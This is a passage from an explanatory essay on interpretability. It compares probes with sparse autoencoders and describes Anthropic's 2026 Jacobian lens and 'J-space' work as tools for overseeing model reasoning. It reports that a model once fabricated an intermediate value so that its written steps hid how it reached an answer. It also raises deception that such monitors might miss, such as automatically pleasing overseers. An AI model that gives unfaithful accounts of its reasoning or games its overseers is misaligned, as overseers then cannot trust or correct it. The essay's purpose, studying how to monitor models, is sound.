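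Anthropic had made a rougher comparison a year earlier and got the opposite result. Templeton and colleagues computed directions by subtracting activations, much as in representation engineering, using the one or few examples that they had used to find each feature. They could not interpret these directions from the text that activated them, and in most cases steering with them did not work as expected, even when steering with the feature did. They limited this finding to cases where examples are scarce.

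The two findings are compatible. A probe is probably the better choice for someone who knows what to detect and has plenty of labelled examples, and it takes far less compute. An autoencoder has an advantage when nobody knows what to look for, as with the feature for internal conflict. That is a smaller role than many people expected in 2023, because most practical jobs, such as blocking harmful requests, have a known target and plenty of labelled examples. The role is still important if the worry is about behaviour that developers haven't thought of.

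### What a model is about to say

In July, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's most discussed interpretability paper of 2026. They looked only for the part of a model's activations that the model could put into words, and did not try to list every feature.

The name comes from a theory of consciousness in which most of what a brain does is automatic, and a small part enters a shared "workspace", where a person can report it and reason with it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader whose brain adjusts their posture without their knowledge, but who can describe their plan for where to go shopping.

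The new tool is called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an activation's causal effect on the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. If a pattern of activation in a middle layer tends to make the word "Texas" more likely later on, the lens would label that pattern "Texas", even in a text where the model outputs "Austin" without mentioning Texas.

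Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns the J-space. They report that a model can describe what is in the J-space, can bring something into it on request and keep it there, and uses it for the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. Other parts of the model can use the contents for many purposes. Most of the model's processing happens outside the J-space.

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary by two neuroscientists who work on global workspace theory. They had several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey before publication, and the paper they comment on changed partly in response to their questions. That probably improved the paper, but it also means the commentary isn't a fully independent check. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results don't demonstrate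 that Claude has experiences or that it lacks them.

For the 2023 dispute, the silent reasoning matters more than consciousness. Segerie expected that people could oversee the first models of human ability by reading the reasoning they write out. The Haiku study found cases that make relying on this less safe. Given a mathematical problem and an answer to aim for, the model sometimes worked backwards and made up an intermediate value to fit, so the written steps did not show how it had reached the answer. Choosing a rhyme in advance or using Texas as an unwritten intermediate step is far simpler than planning a takeover. But the model clearly does some reasoning without writing it down, and a lens that can read part of that reasoning would be a useful addition to reading the text.

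It would not give the completeness that Greenblatt and Olah wanted, because it leaves out whatever the model does automatically. It might also miss the kind of deception that worried Hubinger. If a model's strategy of pleasing its overseers has become automatic, like the habit of recommending chocolate, the strategy may never enter the J-space.
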